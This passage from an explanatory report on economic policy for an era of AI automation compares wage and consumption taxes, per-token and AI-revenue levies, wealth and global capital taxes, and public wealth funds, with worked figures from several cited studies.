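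The subsidy would still make sense if her work brought at least $4 an hour of other benefits. Korinek and Juelfs count both benefits to other people, such as social ties and political stability, and benefits to the worker that she fails to foresee. They doubt that voters could agree on the size of either, and expect clubs, schools or other institutions to provide most of these benefits more cheaply in the long run.

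Guaranteed jobs and hiring mandates, like state jobs in the Gulf, give people a reason to hold a job but little reason to do it well. For example, a government could require firms to employ a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit, or pay a penalty for each missing worker. If the penalty were $30,000 a year, a firm would pay up to that much for someone who produced nothing. The job would still provide an income and somewhere to go each morning.

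### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so automation could reduce their revenue just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s / (1 + e × s)

Here s is the labour share and e measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. With e at 0.5, the formula gives:

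| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output. If the labour share were 30%, raising that much from wages alone would require the government to tax them at close to 87%. That tax would weaken the incentive to work more than many of the wage cuts that people fear from automation.

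Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption. Under a 25% tax on everything people buy, $100 of wages pays for only $80 of goods, so the tax discourages work as much as a 20% tax on wages. But people who live off their wealth would pay it too. Raising all current US revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%.

Marginal Revolution suggests replacing federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, with a consumption tax. Workers' take-home pay would rise, but they would pay part of the new tax when they shop, so their net gain would come from the part that owners pay.

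Taxing the return on capital discourages saving. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years, but to only $281 if the government takes 30% of each year's return. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary capital returns only when evasion or untaxed work at home limits how much a consumption tax can raise. They would tax land, radio spectrum and monopoly profits more heavily, because owners would keep supplying these even if they earned less from them.

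Long (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* gives a reason to worry less about tax revenue. The richest fifth of American households pay about 26% of their income in federal tax, compared with 21% for all households. If AI speeds up growth and all the gains go to that fifth, federal debt after three decades would be lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be.

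That projection weakens the claim that inequality must leave the government short of money. But the projection would be too optimistic if the gains came mainly from rising share prices, because the United States generally does not tax those gains until owners sell.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would miss most of that economy, so the government would have to tax the capital itself. The same problem arises if a few owners already have all they want to buy. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If people care more about steady spending over time, the rate rises to about 11% in one of their examples. The calculation assumes that the AI systems still pay their taxes.

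### Charging for AI use

The proposals of 2026 are much smaller than any of this. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several American ones. Many would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers.

| Who proposed it | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Mark Cuban, investor | A federal charge on AI companies for each token |
| Mallory McMorrow, Senate candidate in Michigan | A token tax to pay for an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund |
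| Elizabeth Warren, senator | A tax on the energy that data centres use |
| Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo | A 10% surcharge on token bills, set aside for displaced workers |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | A 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models |

A fixed charge per token would be hard to set. According to the critic Dave Friedman, token prices have been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. At that pace, a charge equal to 10% of today's price would be 20 times next year's price. Companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Weinberg's and Amodei's proposals avoid both problems because they tax money rather than the number of tokens.

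Friedman's other main objection is that a tax on American providers would favour foreign ones. Governments can avoid this by taxing AI where customers use it, as they do with other imported services. Korinek and Lockwood would use the ordinary sales-tax system and exempt business customers, because taxing a firm's tools makes production less efficient. The exemption would also remove most of the tax's power to protect jobs, because the firms that replace workers would not pay it. A tax meant to slow automation, like the tax on each automated job discussed earlier, has to fall on those firms.

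None of these levies could replace wages soon. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so a 3% levy on AI revenue would need $10 trillion of that revenue to raise $300 billion, or 1% of output. That is more than enough to pay for a retraining programme, but far too little to provide an income for the whole country.

### Taxing wealth and sharing the proceeds

Bond and Kremens compare three policies in a model where low pay can push people to work longer hours, which lowers pay further. Taxing capital and sharing the proceeds does better than slowing automation or capping working hours, although it lowers growth. The earlier results suggest this is because shorter hours cannot keep wages growing once automation is fast, and slower automation sacrifices some of what machines would have produced. A payment from capital income also lets people cut their own hours, which makes labour scarcer without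 a legal limit.

Wossnig compares taxes in a simulation of 2,000 people over 600 periods, in which capital's share of tasks rises from 50% to about 95%. People earn persistently different returns on their wealth, so fortunes drift apart. Each policy leads to a different Gini coefficient for wealth:

| Policy | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| No government | 0.63 |
| Income tax and basic income | 0.58 |
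| Wealth tax with higher rates on larger fortunes | 0.17 |
| Flat wealth tax of 2% a year | 0.15 |

An income tax with a basic income changes what people can spend each year but leaves most existing fortunes intact. The wealth taxes take part of the shares themselves, and the government gradually comes to own more than half of all shares. The low Gini therefore measures how evenly households divide the rest, and the economy looks more like public ownership than like one with millions of small shareholders.

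The size of the effect depends on the assumption that the rich respond mildly. Under this assumption, a 2% tax leads owners to hide or reclassify only about 1.5% of their taxable wealth and move about 4% abroad. Owners are also assumed to hand over shares at book value, without the fall in prices that heavy selling might cause. Wossnig describes the results as an upper bound for these reasons.

Real owners may respond to a wealth tax far more strongly than Wossnig's formula assumes. In the formula, a one-point tax shrinks the taxable base by less than 1%. Wossnig bases the avoidance figure on research by Marius Brülhart and co-authors. Their study of Swiss cantons, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022), found that a one-point cut in the tax rate raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. Some of that increase came from people moving between cantons and from rising house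 prices, but much of it seemed to come from reduced evasion.

Countries that import their AI have a different problem, because the richest owners live elsewhere. In the simulation, a country like the United Kingdom pays foreign AI companies licence fees worth about an eighth of its output, and foreigners end up owning around 70% of its capital. A tax on British residents' wealth cannot reach those owners. Wossnig finds that Britain would have to tax AI sales where they happen, or withhold part of the fees as they leave the country.

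A 30% withholding tax on fees for imported AI could collect up to about 4% of output. But tax treaties usually don't allow a rate that high, and the fees in the simulation are a guess at what a mature AI industry would charge. If competition drives AI prices down to cost, importing countries would have much less to tax, but they would also send much less money abroad.

### A tax that owners cannot escape

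A wealth tax in one country encourages owners to invest in another. Trammell and Patel therefore argue for a global tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient after full automation. But it would still let capital concentrate, because it taxes what owners spend and not what they accumulate. For Trammell and Patel, spreading power is the main reason to keep private ownership. Korinek and Lockwood's models measure what people can consume, which makes a consumption tax look better.

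Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. In a fully automated economy, the growth rate depends on how much owners reinvest. If capital would otherwise grow by 24% a year and the tax cut that to 22%, the capital stock after 30 years would be 39% smaller than without the tax. It would still be 390 times its original size, so a society could reasonably accept the loss in exchange for wider ownership.

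In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) objects that such a tax would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. If savers insist on an after-tax return of 3–5%, they will respond by investing less, and workers will have fewer machines. In the worked example with two-thirds of tasks automated, reducing capital from 12 units to 10 lowers the wage by 9%. The government would have to give workers about a quarter of the remaining capital income just to offset that loss.

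This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily too soon, but how strong depends on how savers behave. In Moll and colleagues' model, people supply more capital only at a higher return, so owners would bear part of the tax. Once machines can do everything, the wage in the worked example no longer depends on the amount of capital, and the objection no longer applies. Albrecht doubts that the economy will get that far, partly because rapid progress makes AI equipment obsolete quickly, which reduces the return on owning it.

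Taxes on capital would become harder to enforce as automation advanced. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the low-tax country, it takes about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If capital earns 100%, it takes a year. Factories that need no workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

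Countries can pressure tax havens today because most havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Swiss banking secrecy gave way. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

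They see taxes on large inheritances and on natural resources as partial alternatives. People care less about their heirs' money than their own, so taxing large inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. Land and minerals cannot leave the country, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so taxing them could not limit inequality for long.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi notes that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that people remain the main owners of capital and that property claims of any size stay secure. If AI systems came to own most capital, a tax on human fortunes would not reach most of it, and Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI-owned capital would fit better.

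### Buying a stake early

Governments could avoid some of these problems by acquiring shares before automation makes them much more valuable. Korinek and Lockwood describe public wealth funds as a kind of insurance, because the funds would pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if profits replace wages. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies give shares to a public fund that would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. AI companies could also sign windfall clauses, voluntary promises to share exceptionally large profits.

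If such a fund paid out 3% a year, as Norway aims to do, it would need about $136 trillion to pay every American $12,000 a year. That is nearly three-quarters of what all American households own. If automation raised returns enough for the fund to pay out 12%, it would need only a quarter as much. The fund would also give politicians influence over much of the economy, so it would be a poor safeguard against governments that stop listening to people they no longer need.

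Giving shares directly to individuals spreads that power, but some people would sell them to pay the rent and, under full automation, might never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and the child generally cannot withdraw the money before turning 18. At 5% a year, it would grow to about $2,400 by then.

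Shares and dividends would give people a stake in the economy whether or not they worked, so neither would make work a way to get ahead again. To restore that incentive, a government could match what low earners save from their wages. If it added a dollar for each dollar saved, a renter who puts away $3,000 a year would build up a deposit on a home twice as fast. The match would do the least for people whose wages had fallen too low for them to save anything.
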